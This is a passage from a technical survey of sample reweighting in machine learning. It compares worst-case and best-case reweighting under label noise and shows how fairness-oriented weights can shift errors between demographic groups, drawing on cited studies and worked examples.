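Jo and colleagues avoid the ambiguity by setting weights without using the loss. Their method, POTER, builds a reference dataset from validation examples that have clean labels and group labels, mostly from the groups where the shortcut fails. It then solves an optimal transport problem to turn the training data into the reference by moving weight between examples. The solution minimizes the sum of each weight moved times the squared distance between the two examples' features, and weight can move only between examples with the same recorded label.

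The solution gives each training example a number $f_i$, which measures how much the total cost rises when the example gets more weight. The training weights are

$$w_i=\frac{\exp(-f_i/\tau)}{\frac1n\sum_j\exp(-f_j/\tau)} .$$

This is the KL worst-case formula with $-f_i$ in place of the loss. In the earlier example, the duck in a field and the sparrow that an annotator labelled "waterbird" had the same loss. POTER compares both with real waterbirds photographed on land. The duck resembles them and gets a high weight, while the sparrow is far from all of them and gets a low one.

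Jo and colleagues then flipped a fraction of the training labels at random. The table gives worst-group accuracy with 0%, 10% and 30% of labels flipped. AFR retrains the last layer with more weight on high-loss examples, and KNN-RAD first corrects labels by comparing each example with its neighbours.

| Method | Waterbirds | CelebA |
|---|---|---|
| Group DRO, with group labels in training | 90.6 / 72.9 / 52.2 | 89.3 / 66.9 / 54.8 |
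| AFR | 88.3 / 58.7 / 52.9 | 80.9 / 69.4 / 58.8 |
| KNN-RAD | 91.0 / 82.4 / 68.9 | 83.9 / 80.0 / 70.2 |
| POTER | 90.9 / 89.4 / 85.3 | 90.4 / 87.6 / 78.2 |

Group DRO fell as far as AFR even though it cannot single out individual examples. The group sizes explain why, if the recorded label defines the group. Flipping 10% of the Waterbirds labels moves about 350 of the 3,498 landbirds on land into the recorded group "waterbirds on land", which keeps about 50 of its 56 true members. About seven in eight of the group's labels are then wrong, and Group DRO gives the group extra weight because its loss is high.

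In another experiment, all the wrong labels were in the minority groups. As the noise rate there rose from 10% to 60%, KNN-RAD's worst-group accuracy on Waterbirds fell from 88.1% to 7.5%. At 60%, most labels in those groups are wrong, so an example's neighbours tend to outvote the correct label. POTER still reached 78.3% at that noise rate.

POTER's advantage depends on the validation set, which supplies the outside information that the lower bound requires. The set must have clean labels and represent the groups that matter. Jo and colleagues leave open what happens when a group is missing from it.

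### Evidence that high-loss training can survive noise

One recent result seems to contradict DORO's findings. In *Learning Credal Ensembles via Distributionally Robust Optimization*, Wang, Faza and colleagues (2026) train an ensemble of image classifiers called CreDRO. Each member trains on the highest-loss part of every batch, ranging from the top half for the first member to the whole batch for the last. The ensemble uses disagreement between its members to recognise images unlike those it trained on.

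Wang and colleagues flipped 10% and 20% of the CIFAR-10 labels at random and compared CreDRO with a version that picks examples at random instead of by loss. With 20% noise and photographs of house numbers as the unfamiliar images, CreDRO's AUC was 88.9%, compared with 83.8% for the random version and 83.7% for an ensemble of ordinarily trained networks. They explain that wrong labels produce erratic losses while minority examples have consistently high ones, so selecting by loss still picks out minority examples.

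The experiment does not test this explanation, because CIFAR-10 has no minority groups and the researchers did not report which examples the method selected. The explanation also conflicts with the reason trimming works. A classifier that has learned the true pattern keeps giving a mislabelled example a high loss until it memorises the label.

The individual members' accuracy is more informative. With 20% noise, the member trained on the top half of each batch correctly classified 85.4% of clean test images, compared with 83.8% for the member trained on everything. With 10% noise, the two were nearly equal. This is some evidence that emphasising high losses did no harm here and may have helped.

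The comparison with ordinary ensembles is less clear. CreDRO's average advantage in member accuracy shrank from 1.1 points without noise to 0.7 at 10% noise and 0.3 at 20%. Without noise, even the CreDRO member that trains on the whole batch, as in ordinary training, scored 1.3 points above the ordinary ensemble's average member. Some other difference in training must explain this gap, which is as large as CreDRO's whole advantage.

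The number of classes probably explains much of the difference from COMPAS. Suppose all the mislabelled examples land in the top half of each batch, so that 40% of the training weight falls on wrong labels. In CIFAR-10 that 40% is spread over the nine wrong classes, about 4% each, and the true class still has 60%. COMPAS has only two classes, so the whole 40% goes to the one wrong class, and the split is close to even. CreDRO also never gives an example more than twice its usual weight, whereas CVaR on CelebA allowed ten times.

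The CreDRO test does not involve groups in its task or its measure. When Jo and colleagues flipped labels in data with small minority groups, the two methods that rely on high losses lost 22 to 38 points of worst-group accuracy at 30% noise.

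## Discounting suspect labels by minimising over the same set

Worst-case training suffers from label noise because a wrong label usually has a high loss and a high loss attracts weight. Best-case reweighting keeps the same uncertainty set but trains on the reweighting that makes the loss smallest:

$$\min_\theta\;\min_{Q:\,D_f(Q\|P)\le\rho}\;\sum_i q_i\,\ell_i(\theta).$$

### Reversing the weights

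Minimising a weighted loss is the same as maximising the weighted average of $-\ell_i$, so the earlier derivation of the weights applies with every loss's sign flipped. For the χ² divergence,

$$w_i=\frac{(\eta-\ell_i)_+}{\frac1n\sum_j(\eta-\ell_j)_+}.$$

Examples with a loss above $\eta$ get no weight, and the others get more weight the further their loss is below $\eta$. The KL weights become proportional to $\exp(-\ell_i/\tau)$. With the CVaR set, which caps every weight at $1/\alpha$, the best case keeps the fraction $\alpha$ of examples with the lowest losses and drops the rest. Researchers who work on noisy labels call this small-loss selection.

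The ten examples with one wrong label consist of seven majority examples with a loss of 0.2, two minority examples with a loss of 1.0, and the mislabelled example with a loss of 3.0. A χ² radius of 1/9 is just large enough to delete one example and share its weight equally among the others. Deleting the mislabelled example would give a weighted loss of 0.378. The inner minimisation gives a slightly lower loss of 0.357 by reducing the mislabelled example's weight to 0.07 and each minority example's to 0.86, while raising each majority example's to 1.17.

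| Rule | Weight at 0.2 | Weight at 1.0 (minority) | Weight at 3.0 (wrong label) | Minority's share of the weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ERM | 1 | 1 | 1 | 20% |
| Small-loss selection, lowest 90% | 1.11 | 1.11 | 0 | 22% |
| χ², r = 1/9 | 1.17 | 0.86 | 0.07 | 17% |
| KL, radius 0.105 | 1.24 | 0.60 | 0.10 | 12% |
| χ², r = 1/4 | 1.32 | 0.38 | 0 | 8% |
| χ², r = 1 | 1.43 | 0 | 0 | 0% |

The second, third and fourth rows suit a dataset with 10% wrong labels, and the fifth suits 20%. The true rate here is 10%. The minority loses weight under every rule except small-loss selection, which works here because it drops the right number of examples. If all ten labels were correct, small-loss selection would drop a minority example. At $r=1$, the radius used earlier for worst-case training, the minority and the mislabelled example both get zero weight.

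A low best-case loss is also weaker evidence than a low worst-case loss. The best-case loss is only a lower bound on the loss for populations in the uncertainty set, so a classifier can have a best-case loss near zero and still do badly on clean data.

Refitting also reinforces best-case weights, instead of correcting them as it does worst-case weights. In the toy problem with 90% of people at −1 and 10% at +1, ERM gives $\theta=-0.8$. KL weights with $\tau=2$ then cut the minority's share of the weight from 10% to 2.2%. Refitting moves $\theta$ to −0.96, which raises the minority's loss from 3.24 to 3.83 and cuts its share to 1.6%. With a χ² radius of 1/9, the minority loses all its weight in the first round and $\theta$ goes to −1, even though every label in the problem is correct.

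### Weights for one batch at a time

Kumar and Amid (2021), in *Constrained Instance and Class Reweighting for Robust Learning under Label Noise*, give the best-case weights for any f-divergence. When the weights average 1, the formula is

$$w_i=(f')^{-1}\!\left(\frac{-\ell_i-\mu+\nu_i}{\lambda}\right).$$

$\lambda$ is the coefficient on the divergence, and $\mu$ keeps the average weight at 1. The term $\nu_i$ is zero unless the weight would otherwise be negative, in which case it raises the weight to zero. Since $f$ is convex, the inverse of its derivative $f'$ is increasing, so the weight falls as the loss rises. The reverse KL divergence, with $f(t)=-\log t$, is a third option besides χ² and KL. It makes the weights proportional to $1/(\ell_i+\mu)$, so they fall slowly and never reach zero. With $\mu=0.5$, the ten examples get weights of 1.23, 0.57 or 0.25.

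The procedure alternates between weights and parameters:

1. Draw a batch and compute its losses with $\theta$ fixed.
2. Compute the weights from the formula, using a value of $\lambda$ or $\mu$ that the user tunes instead of the radius.
3. Take a gradient step on $\theta$ with the weights fixed.

The method stores no weights between batches, so it also works on streaming data. Kumar and Amid illustrate it on 1,000 points that form two interlocking crescents, one per class, with 30% of the labels flipped. After 20 epochs, a small network trained with ERM had fitted its boundary to the wrong labels, while a network that started using the weights after epoch 6 followed the crescents. Starting late makes sense because an untrained network's losses are little help in identifying wrong labels.

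Working in batches biases this method too. Kumar and Amid prove that the average of the batch minimums is at least the minimum over the whole population. The method still downweights the hardest examples in a batch with no wrong labels, and the weights still average 1 when every label in a batch is wrong.

Qi, Xu and colleagues (2023), in *Attentional-Biased Stochastic Gradient Descent*, deal with this by dividing by a running average from past batches:

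$$w_i=\frac{\exp(\ell_i/\lambda)}{s},\qquad s\leftarrow(1-\gamma)\,s+\gamma\cdot\text{(batch average of }\exp(\ell/\lambda)).$$

For the ten examples with $\lambda=-1$, $s$ settles near 0.65. If a later batch contained only mislabelled examples with a loss of 3.0, each would get a weight of about 0.08, whereas normalising within the batch would give each a weight of 1. Qi and colleagues prove that the algorithm converges to a stationary point, a guarantee that Kumar and Amid's version lacks. Each step needs one backward pass, compared with three for methods that learn the weights from a validation set.

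A positive $\lambda$ gives the KL worst case, which is meant for data with rare classes, and a negative $\lambda$ gives the best case, which is meant for noisy labels. The sign applies to the whole dataset, which is a problem when the data have both rare classes and noisy labels. With $\lambda=1$, the majority, minority and mislabelled examples get weights of 0.36, 0.80 and 5.90. With $\lambda=-1$, they get 1.26, 0.56 and 0.08. Both settings give minority examples less weight than ERM does. Qi and colleagues suggest adjusting the magnitude of $\lambda$ to balance the two needs, but increasing it only moves all the weights closer to 1.

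Kumar and Amid also reweight the possible labels of each example. In one version, the loss becomes a mixture of the loss for the recorded label and the loss for the label the classifier currently predicts. This moves the training target towards the true label for the sparrow that an annotator labelled "waterbird", but towards the wrong label for the duck in a field, which a background-based classifier predicts is a landbird.

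### ANTIDOTE

Jeremiah Birrell and Reza Ebrahimi (2025) develop the idea further in *Learning to Forget with Information Divergence Reweighted Objectives for Noisy Labels*. Their method, ANTIDOTE, constrains the divergence to a radius $\delta$ and, like worst-case training, solves a dual problem in two numbers:

$$\text{best-case loss}=\max_{\lambda>0,\;\nu}\Big\{-\lambda\delta-\nu-\frac1n\sum_i\lambda f^*\Big(-\frac{\ell_i+\nu}{\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

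For the KL divergence, one number is enough:

$$\text{best-case loss}=\max_{\lambda>0}\Big\{-\lambda\delta-\lambda\log\Big(\frac1n\sum_i e^{-\ell_i/\lambda}\Big)\Big\}.$$

Birrell and Ebrahimi call the training "adversarial" because it now alternates a minimisation with a maximisation. The maximisation only finds the multipliers for the best-case weights, so it does not work against the classifier. For the ten examples with $\delta=0.105$, the maximum is at $\lambda\approx1.1$ and the best-case loss is 0.32, half the average loss of 0.64. In practice, they also add a small fixed penalty on the divergence, which improves results and prevents numerical problems.

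With χ² and related divergences, an example whose loss exceeds $-\nu$ does not affect the gradient step, which is called forgetting. Because $\nu$ changes during training, an example forgotten at one step can affect a later one. Examples that the classifier already fits well have small gradients, so training concentrates on those with moderately high losses.

The extra computation is small. Training on CIFAR-10 for 120 epochs took 3 minutes 52 seconds, compared with 3 minutes 36 seconds for ERM.

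### When the true labels are the only solution

Birrell and Ebrahimi prove that, under certain conditions, the only classifier that minimises the best-case loss is the one that predicts the true labels. Let $\epsilon$ be the share of wrong labels. The theorem uses the radius

$$\delta=\epsilon f(0)+(1-\epsilon)\,f\Big(\frac1{1-\epsilon}\Big),$$

which is $\log\frac{1}{1-\epsilon}$ for KL and $\frac{\epsilon}{1-\epsilon}$ for χ². At 20% noise these are 0.223 and 0.25. The main assumptions are:

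- The input determines the true label.
- Every input has the same noise rate $\epsilon$, and no wrong label is as likely as the true one.
- Some setting of the model predicts every true label with complete confidence.
- The loss is zero only when the model predicts the recorded label with complete confidence.

The radius is just large enough to delete every wrong label and raise the weight of the rest equally. The uncertainty set therefore contains a clean dataset, on which the true classifier has zero loss. Any other classifier agrees with a smaller share of the recorded labels, because at some inputs it predicts a label that is less common than the true one. Bringing its loss to zero would require deleting more than a share $\epsilon$ of the data, which the radius does not allow.

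The argument does not require equal noise rates across groups, because it compares only the total share of recorded labels that each classifier matches. The rates can differ as long as the radius reflects the average rate and the true label is the most common one for every input. The argument fails for a two-class group with 60% wrong labels, such as the minority groups in the hardest test by Jo and colleagues.

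Unequal groups also make the method more sensitive to a badly chosen radius. With two classes, a classifier that is wrong about a whole group and right about everyone else needs extra deletions equal to the group's share of the data times $(1 - 2 \times \text{the group's noise rate})$. For a group with 5% of the data and 10% wrong labels, this is 4% of the data. If the overall noise rate is 10% and the trainer sets the radius for 14%, that classifier has a best-case loss of zero, the same as the true one, so the objective doesn't favour either. If 40% of the group's labels are wrong, overestimating the overall noise rate by one percentage point is enough.

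Two of the other assumptions can fail even when every label is correct. One fails because features do not fully determine whether a person reoffends or becomes ill. If 70% of people with the same features have the positive label, best-case training tends to treat the other 30% as noise, even if they all belong to one minority group. The other, about the model, fails when the model cannot fit two groups at once, as in the toy problem, where setting the radius for 10% noise deleted the 10% minority.

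The theorem also concerns the whole population, in which the same input occurs with both right and wrong labels. On a finite sample, a network that memorises every recorded label has zero loss without any reweighting, so the solution is no longer unique. In practice, ANTIDOTE relies on networks learning common patterns before they memorise exceptions. Once a wrong label has almost no weight, training does little to make the network memorise it. The results of Zhai and colleagues on fading weights do not rule this out, because they assume that no weight shrinks to zero.

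### Accuracy on noisy benchmarks

Birrell and Ebrahimi compared the KL version of ANTIDOTE with ERM and 14 other loss functions on CIFAR-10. The table gives test accuracy in per cent after the last epoch, averaged over three runs.

| Wrong labels in training | ERM | Best other loss | ANTIDOTE |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.5 | 91.4 | 91.9 |
| 20% symmetric | 75.5 | 89.3 | 90.3 |
| 60% symmetric | 39.2 | 80.4 | 83.2 |
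| 80% symmetric | 19.0 | 59.0 | 60.7 |
| 20% asymmetric | 83.8 | 88.6 | 89.9 |
| 40% asymmetric | 75.3 | 79.4 | 84.6 |

The asymmetric noise relabels some trucks as automobiles, birds as airplanes and deer as horses, and swaps some cat and dog labels. The other five classes keep their correct labels, so the noise rate varies with the input, which violates the theorem's assumption. ANTIDOTE still had its largest lead at 40% asymmetric noise, which is consistent with the argument that equal rates are unnecessary. On CIFAR-100, it reached 57.9% at this noise level, compared with 48.5% for ε-softmax, the most recent competing method.

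Reporting the last epoch exaggerates the gain over ERM, because ERM keeps memorising wrong labels as training continues. Hanselle and colleagues measured a similar effect for Mixup, which trains on blends of pairs of images and their labels. With 25% wrong labels, its lead over ERM was 7.2 points after 180 epochs, but 1.9 points when validation data determined the length of each run. ANTIDOTE's results on CIFAR-100N, which has labels from human annotators, use the best epoch. ANTIDOTE reached 62.2%, compared with 55.5% for ERM and 61.8% for ε-softmax. On WebVision, a set of photographs from the web, ANTIDOTE reached 72.1% and ERM 66.1%.

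All of these figures are average accuracies. The CIFAR test sets have equal numbers of images in every class, and none of the tests measures accuracy on small groups.

### What discounting does to rare groups

The most direct measurements come from Wei, Feng and colleagues (2024), in *Understanding and Mitigating the Bias in Sample Selection*. They trained a network on CIFAR-100 with 60% symmetric noise and counted how many images of each class small-loss selection kept. CIFAR-100's classes are equal in size, but the selected set was unbalanced, and the imbalance grew during training. Classes that were hard to tell apart had higher losses, so selection dropped more of their images. The network then had fewer examples of those classes to learn from, so their losses stayed high.

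Between epochs 100 and 200, selection became more accurate for the favoured classes and less accurate for the others. A second criterion, which drops images whose predicted class keeps changing, had the same effect. This is the same feedback as in the toy problem, but it occurs in a real network and involves classes instead of groups.

Their remedy samples more often from classes with few selected images and uses extra output layers to choose the images. On CIFAR-100 with 40% symmetric noise, it reached 72.0%, compared with 51.6% for an earlier method with the same selection criterion. The new method also uses Mixup, so this comparison doesn't show how much the rebalancing contributes.

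Liu (2021), in *Understanding Instance-Level Label Noise*, explains theoretically why rare examples are harder to repair. The analysis covers loss correction, which uses the known noise rate $e$ to undo the average effect of wrong labels. Suppose there are two classes and a share $p$ of the labels on a set of near-identical examples is wrong. Loss correction amounts to training as if the share were

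$$\frac{p-e}{1-2e},$$

limited to between 0 and 1. With $e=0.3$ and one wrong label among three, the share falls from 33% to 8%. With two wrong among three, it rises from 67% to 92%. The correction therefore strengthens whichever label is in the majority. Among three examples, the wrong label has the majority 22% of the time, but among 25 examples this happens less than 2% of the time.

Liu proves that loss correction usually helps frequent examples and has a substantial chance of harming rare ones. The published lower bound on that chance is too high for the rarest examples. At 20% noise, the bound is 57% for an example that occurs once, although its single label is wrong only 20% of the time. Label smoothing, a gentler treatment, spreads part of every training target evenly across the classes and does better than loss correction when most of an example's labels are wrong.

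Liu does not analyse best-case reweighting, but that method can fail in the same way. If two of three similar examples have the same wrong label and the network learns that label, the correctly labelled example has a high loss and loses its weight.

Using the two remedies in sequence, by training a noise-resistant model first and then emphasising the examples it gets wrong, fails for a reason explained in *Label Noise Robustness for Domain-Agnostic Fair Corrections via Nearest Neighbors Label Spreading* (2024). A noise-resistant model's predictions correctly differ from wrong labels, so mislabelled examples join the neglected minority in the set of errors. If 50 of 1,000 examples belong to the minority and a tenth of all labels are wrong, the set contains about 95 mislabelled majority examples and at most 45 correctly labelled minority ones. In the paper's test, the first model found the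 true minority examples at every noise level, but the mislabelled majority examples increasingly outnumbered them.

Jo and colleagues avoid this harm by solving the best-case problem for their transport scores instead of the losses. Their strong results on minority groups under label noise suggest that the harm comes more from using the loss as a signal than from the minimisation. But those results depend on a clean validation set, which ANTIDOTE does not need.

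### The best or worst case as one setting among several

Hanselle and colleagues identify three design decisions in robust training. The first is the reference data, which may be the original sample or an enriched version such as Mixup. The second is the uncertainty set around that data, and the third is whether to train on the best or the worst case in the set. A high-loss example "may be mislabeled or merely rare", so they try both cases and use validation data to choose between them.

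They also ask when combining methods adds anything. For linear models with squared loss, Mixup does not change the solution. Adding random noise to the inputs and smoothing the labels change the solution in different ways, and using both gives solutions that neither can reach alone. Mixup does have an effect with the log loss, so these results do not transfer directly to ordinary classifiers.

Their vision experiment trained networks on clean CIFAR-10 images and tested them on images with 19 kinds of corruption, such as blur, fog and sensor noise. They tried all 32 combinations of five methods: input noise, Mixup, label smoothing, KL reweighting and adversarial training, which trains on slightly altered images chosen to raise the loss. When they chose settings using kinds of corruption that were not in the test, the error was 25.1% for ERM, 25.3% for KL reweighting alone, 16.7% for adversarial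 training alone and 14.8% for the best combination. When they used only clean validation images, combining methods reduced the error by only 0.4 points, from 24.4% to 24.0%.

Combining more methods did not always help. Among all 32 combinations of the five methods, the best used three and had an error of 15.7%, compared with 16.3% for all five. Adding KL reweighting to adversarial training lowered the error from 20.8% to 17.3%. But the researchers chose settings separately for each combination, so part of this gain may come from a different strength of adversarial training.

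The reweighting was mild throughout because the search ranges kept the χ² divergence of the weights below about 0.11 for the worst case and 0.05 for the best case, far less than the 0.33 needed to delete a quarter of the data. Hanselle and colleagues set these ranges from tests with 0% and 25% label noise, and the validation labels had the same noise as the training labels. A classifier that ignores wrong training labels has a high loss on wrong validation labels, which may have pushed the best-case range down.

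The second experiment trained reward models on pairs of language model answers in which people had marked the more helpful one, then tested them on pairs from a different task, in which people had marked the less harmful one. ERM picked the wrong answer 49.0% of the time, close to chance, and KL reweighting alone 49.2%. Adding random noise to the inputs reduced the error to 38.8%. With validation data only from the helpfulness task, the selected combination had 47.4% error and the selected single method 48.0%. With half of the harmlessness data used for selection, the errors were 32.1% and 38.6%. Most of the improvement thus depended on labelled examples from the harmlessness task.

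In a third test, Hanselle and colleagues applied KL worst-case weights to the four Waterbirds groups. Worst-group accuracy was 76.6% for ERM, 79.7% for full Group DRO and 82.4% for a partial version that kept some weight on every group. The difference between the last two was within the variation between runs. Full Group DRO may have scored lower because the smallest group was missing from about a fifth of the batches, and in those batches the weights favoured the worst group present.

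On CIFAR-10, where the main tests had no added label noise, 12 of the 15 selected configurations with KL reweighting used the worst case. On the reward data, where human preferences are inconsistent, three of five used the best case. One would expect this difference from the noise in each dataset, but five configurations are too few to establish a pattern.

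## When reweighting helps a group and when it moves errors to another

Weights can favour the right group, with every label correct, and still do more harm than good. Suppose a test gives everyone a score, spread evenly between 0 and 1, and people count as positive if their score exceeds a cut-off. The correct cut-off is 0.4 for a majority of 80 people and 0.6 for a minority of 20. A classifier with one shared cut-off $t$ between these values makes, on average,

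$$80\,(t-0.4)+20\,(0.6-t)=60t-20$$

errors. ERM on the number of errors therefore puts the cut-off at 0.4 and makes 4 errors, all in the minority, whose error rate is 20%. The minimax solution over the two groups is 0.5, where both groups have an error rate of 10%. That is 8 errors in the majority and 2 in the minority, or 10 in all. Two fewer errors in one group cost eight more in the other. A classifier that can use group membership makes no errors at all.

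Fixed weights do worse here. If the minority has a share $q$ of the total weight, the weighted error changes with $t$ at the rate $1-2q$. Any share below one half leaves the cut-off at 0.4, so even tripling the minority's weight has no effect. Any share above one half moves it to 0.6, where the classifier makes 16 errors, all in the majority. A smoother loss would move the cut-off gradually, but moving it to help one group would still hurt the other.

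### Who pays for the gain

The competition follows from the definition of ERM. If group $g$ has a share $p_g$ of the data and a training loss $R_g$, ERM minimises $\sum_g p_gR_g$. For any other classifier $\theta$,

$$\sum_g p_g\big(R_g(\theta)-R_g(\theta_{\text{ERM}})\big)\ge 0.$$

If one group's training loss falls below its ERM value, another group's must rise above its own. In the example, the minority's error rate fell by 10 points, so the majority's had to rise by at least 2.5, and it rose by 10.

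The exact minimax solution never has a higher worst-group training loss than ERM, since ERM's classifier is one of the candidates. Other groups' training losses can rise. Neither result necessarily holds for accuracy on new data. ERM is optimal only for the training loss, so a different classifier can in principle be more accurate for every group at test time. It can also be much less accurate on average, as CVaR was on CelebA, where it lost 12 points.

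Some of the harm to other groups is avoidable. Suppose one group has an error rate of 30% under every available classifier, while another group's is 10% under one classifier and 25% under a second. Both classifiers are minimax solutions because the worst group's error is 30% under each. *Minimax Pareto Fairness* (2020) rules out the second by accepting only solutions in which no group's error can be reduced without raising another's. *Lexicographically Fair Learning* (2021) minimises the worst group's error, then the second worst, and so on. *Minimax Group Fairness* (Diana, Gill and colleagues, 2020) lets the designer relax the minimax requirement in exchange for better overall accuracy. It also reports datasets on which minimax training is strongly preferable to equalising the groups' errors.

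### When ERM already serves every group

In the cut-off example, the conflict disappears when the classifier can use each person's group. Often it has only a clue, such as an occupation or a postcode. Suppose the clue is equally likely to indicate the right group for everyone, regardless of score, and the classifier can use a separate cut-off for each value of the clue.

| How often the clue is right | ERM: majority / minority error rate | ERM: total errors | Minimax: majority / minority error rate | Minimax: total errors |
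|---|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (useless) | 0% / 20% | 4 | 10% / 10% | 10 |
| 75% | 0% / 20% | 4 | 5% / 5% | 5 |
| 90% | 2% / 2% | 2 | 2% / 2% | 2 |
| 100% | 0% / 0% | 0 | 0% / 0% | 0 |

ERM does not use the clue until it is right more than 80% of the time, because below that level most people with the "minority" clue belong to the majority. Reweighting is most useful in the 75% row, where it makes the classifier use the clue and cuts the minority's error rate from 20% to 5%, while adding one error in total. Reweighting cannot produce the same gain when the clue is useless, and it is unnecessary when the clue is good because ERM already uses it.

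Singh, Kleindessner and colleagues (2023), in *When do Minimax-fair Learning and Empirical Risk Minimization Coincide?*, prove a general version. If the features determine the group, and the model class can combine a separate predictor for each group into one model, then ERM gives every group the lowest training loss it could have. Otherwise, swapping in a better predictor for one group would lower the average loss without leaving the model class, but ERM already minimizes that loss. The same result holds even when the features don't determine the group, provided that group membership adds no information about the label beyond the features and the model predicts as well as the features allow. The cut-off example doesn't meet these conditions, because two people who both score 0.5 have different correct labels.

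Singh and colleagues tested the theory on 36 combinations of tabular data and groups, including census income data, hospital records and COMPAS. They gave every model the group label as a feature. For all five kinds of classifier, ERM's worst-group test accuracy averaged less than one point below that of minimax training. The result was weaker with log loss, and for logistic regression they could not rule out that ERM was worse. When they limited decision trees to two levels, they could no longer rule out a one-point loss of accuracy, which fits the role of model capacity.

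These are averages over datasets, so a single dataset could still benefit from minimax training. The minimax algorithm also has no convergence guarantee for non-convex losses, and the neural networks it trained sometimes had very low accuracy, which made ERM look better.

The theory also explains why Group DRO gains so much on Waterbirds. Each group in that dataset combines a label with a background, and the features cannot determine the group because it depends partly on the label that the classifier has to predict. Gains are harder to find when groups are demographic and models are flexible. *MEDFAIR*, a benchmark of eleven algorithms on ten medical-imaging datasets, found no significant improvement in fairness over ERM.

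### A controlled test of error shift

The fixed weights of Kamiran and Calders, which involve no minimax game, can shift errors between groups even when ERM already performs as well as it can on every group. Ionescu and colleagues measured the effect of these weights on simulated patients, whose labels were correct by construction.

Ionescu and colleagues tested six scenarios with 10,000 people each. Group A made up 20% or 50% of the people, and the condition affected 7%, 10% or 13.5% of group A and 10% of group B. In each of 3,000 repetitions, they trained six classifiers on 70% of the people, with and without the weights, and tested them on the rest. Every model used the group indicator and three other predictors, and flagged anyone with a predicted risk above 50%.

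When the groups had the same prevalence, the weights made almost no difference. Otherwise they improved the usual fairness measures. When group A was a minority with the higher prevalence, the gap in false negative rates between the groups shrank from 10.3 points to 2.1 with logistic regression. But A's own false negative rate rose from 30.7% to 36.8%, which is 82 more missed cases per 10,000 members. That rise accounts for 74% of the narrowing. The share was 42% when the groups were the same size and 15% when the higher-prevalence group was the majority.

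The exchange is nearly even in numbers of people. Among 10,000 people, A has about 270 cases and B about 800, so the weights add about 16 missed cases in A and remove about 17 in B. When A is instead a minority with the lower prevalence, its false negative rate falls by 11.2 points and B's rises by 2.0, which removes about 16 missed cases in A and adds about 16 in B. Overall accuracy changed by less than 0.1 points for every classifier and condition, so the exchange would not be noticeable from overall accuracy alone.

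The cause lies in the weights themselves. For an example with label $y$ in group $g$, the Kamiran–Calders formula reduces to $w(g,y)=P(y)/P(y\mid g)$. Among people in group $g$ with the same features, weighting multiplies the odds of a positive label by $w(g,1)/w(g,0)$. The logarithm of that ratio is

$$\operatorname{logit}P(Y{=}1)-\operatorname{logit}P(Y{=}1\mid g),\qquad \operatorname{logit}p=\log\frac{p}{1-p}.$$

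Each group's log-odds therefore move towards the overall prevalence. A majority's log-odds move less than a minority's because the majority largely determines that prevalence and so starts closer to it. If A makes up 20% of the people and has a prevalence of 13.5%, the overall prevalence is 10.7% and A's log-odds move by −0.26. A member of A now needs an original risk of about 57% to be flagged.

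| Group with the higher prevalence | Shift in its log-odds | Rise in its false negative rate (points) | Extra missed cases per 10,000 members |
|---|---|---|---|
| Minority (13.5% against 10%) | −0.26 | 6.1 | 82 |
| Half the people (13.5% against 10%) | −0.16 | 3.6 | 48 |
| Half the people (10% against 7%) | −0.18 | 5.3 | 53 |
| Majority (10% against 7%) | −0.07 | 2.0 | 20 |

For a similar shift, the rise is larger in the third row than in the second, because a group with lower prevalence has more of its cases near the 50% line.

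Across the six classifiers, the minority's false negative rate rose by 3.9 to 6.2 points. Unlike the others, the decision tree started with almost no gap between the groups, and the weights created a 4.3-point gap in the opposite direction, against the minority. With the tree, the weights also harmed the higher-prevalence group about equally whether it was a minority or half the people.

Ionescu and colleagues list several limits of their simulation. The predictors were independent of group membership, whereas in real records other columns act as proxies for race or sex, and hospitals often leave race out of the model. The simulation had one binary group attribute, one cut-off and no label noise. It also did not compare the weights with alternatives. They suggest next testing a separate cut-off for each group that equalises false negative rates.

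### When the records undercount a group

The same shift can be a correction if the recorded prevalence is wrong. Ionescu and colleagues point out that records may miss cases of postpartum depression among minority mothers, so raising these mothers' predicted risk can bring it closer to the truth. A dataset with a recorded prevalence of 7% in one group and 10% in another looks the same whether or not those figures are correct.

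*Identifying and Correcting Label Bias in Machine Learning* (Jiang and Nachum, 2019) makes explicit the assumption behind such a correction. It supposes that the true labels satisfy a fairness constraint, such as equal prevalence in every group, and that the recorded labels are the closest to them in KL divergence among labels with a given amount of bias. For equal prevalence, this implies that bias shifts the log-odds of a positive label by the same amount for every member of a group, and that weighting can undo the shift. A positive example in group $g$ gets weight $e^{\lambda_g}/(1+e^{\lambda_g})$ and a negative one gets $1/(1+e^{\lambda_g})$, which shifts the group's log-odds by $\lambda_g$.

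Kamiran and Calders compute that shift from the prevalences. Jiang and Nachum search for it:

1. Train a classifier with the current weights.
2. Measure how far each group's rate of positive predictions is from the overall rate.
3. Raise $\lambda_g$ for groups below the overall rate and lower it for groups above.
4. Recompute the weights and train again.

Training on the recorded labels with the right weights is provably equivalent to training on the true labels with some kinds of people counting more than others. The bound on the classifier's distance from the truth shrinks as $n^{-1/(4+2D)}$ for $n$ training examples and $D$ features. With ten features, halving the bound takes about 17 million times as much data.

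Whether reweighting helps a group depends largely on whether bias shifts log-odds by a constant. If half of a group's cases go unrecorded, whatever the patient's risk, a weighting must multiply the odds by 2.25 to recover a true risk of 20%. The table shows what the same weighting does at other risk levels.

| True risk | Recorded risk | Risk after weighting |
|---|---|---|
| 20% | 10% | 20% |
| 40% | 20% | 36% |
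| 60% | 30% | 49% |
| 80% | 40% | 60% |

The correction helps at every risk level, but it is too small for the patients at highest risk. A patient with a true risk of 60% still gets an estimate just below a 50% cut-off.

Jiang and Nachum tested the method with logistic regression on five standard datasets. On Adult, the violation of demographic parity fell from 0.117 to 0.004, while the error rate rose from 14.2% to 16.5%. On data about crime in American communities, the violation fell from 0.421 to 0.011, while the error rate rose from 11.6% to 30.1%. Since 30% of the communities are labeled "high crime", a classifier that never predicted "high crime" would have about the same error rate. These error rates are measured against the recorded labels, so they cannot show whether the weighted classifier was closer to the truth.

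In an experiment where the true labels were known, Jiang and Nachum changed the labels of 20% of the training images of handwritten digits to "2" and then required the classifier to predict "2" for 10% of images, the true rate. Accuracy on correctly labelled test images was 88.2% for ERM, 96.2% for their method and 97.9% for training on the true labels. The correction therefore works when the designer knows the true rate, which is hard to know in medicine or lending.

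*A Pre-processing Method for Fairness in Ranking* (2021) adapts the correction to ranked lists. *How Far Can Fairness Constraints Help Recover From Biased Data?* (2023) analyses the related approach of imposing a fairness constraint on the biased labels. It shows that the most accurate classifier satisfying the constraint applies a separate cut-off to each group's predicted probability. For a flexible model, that amounts to shifting the log-odds by group.

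### Parity at the majority's rate

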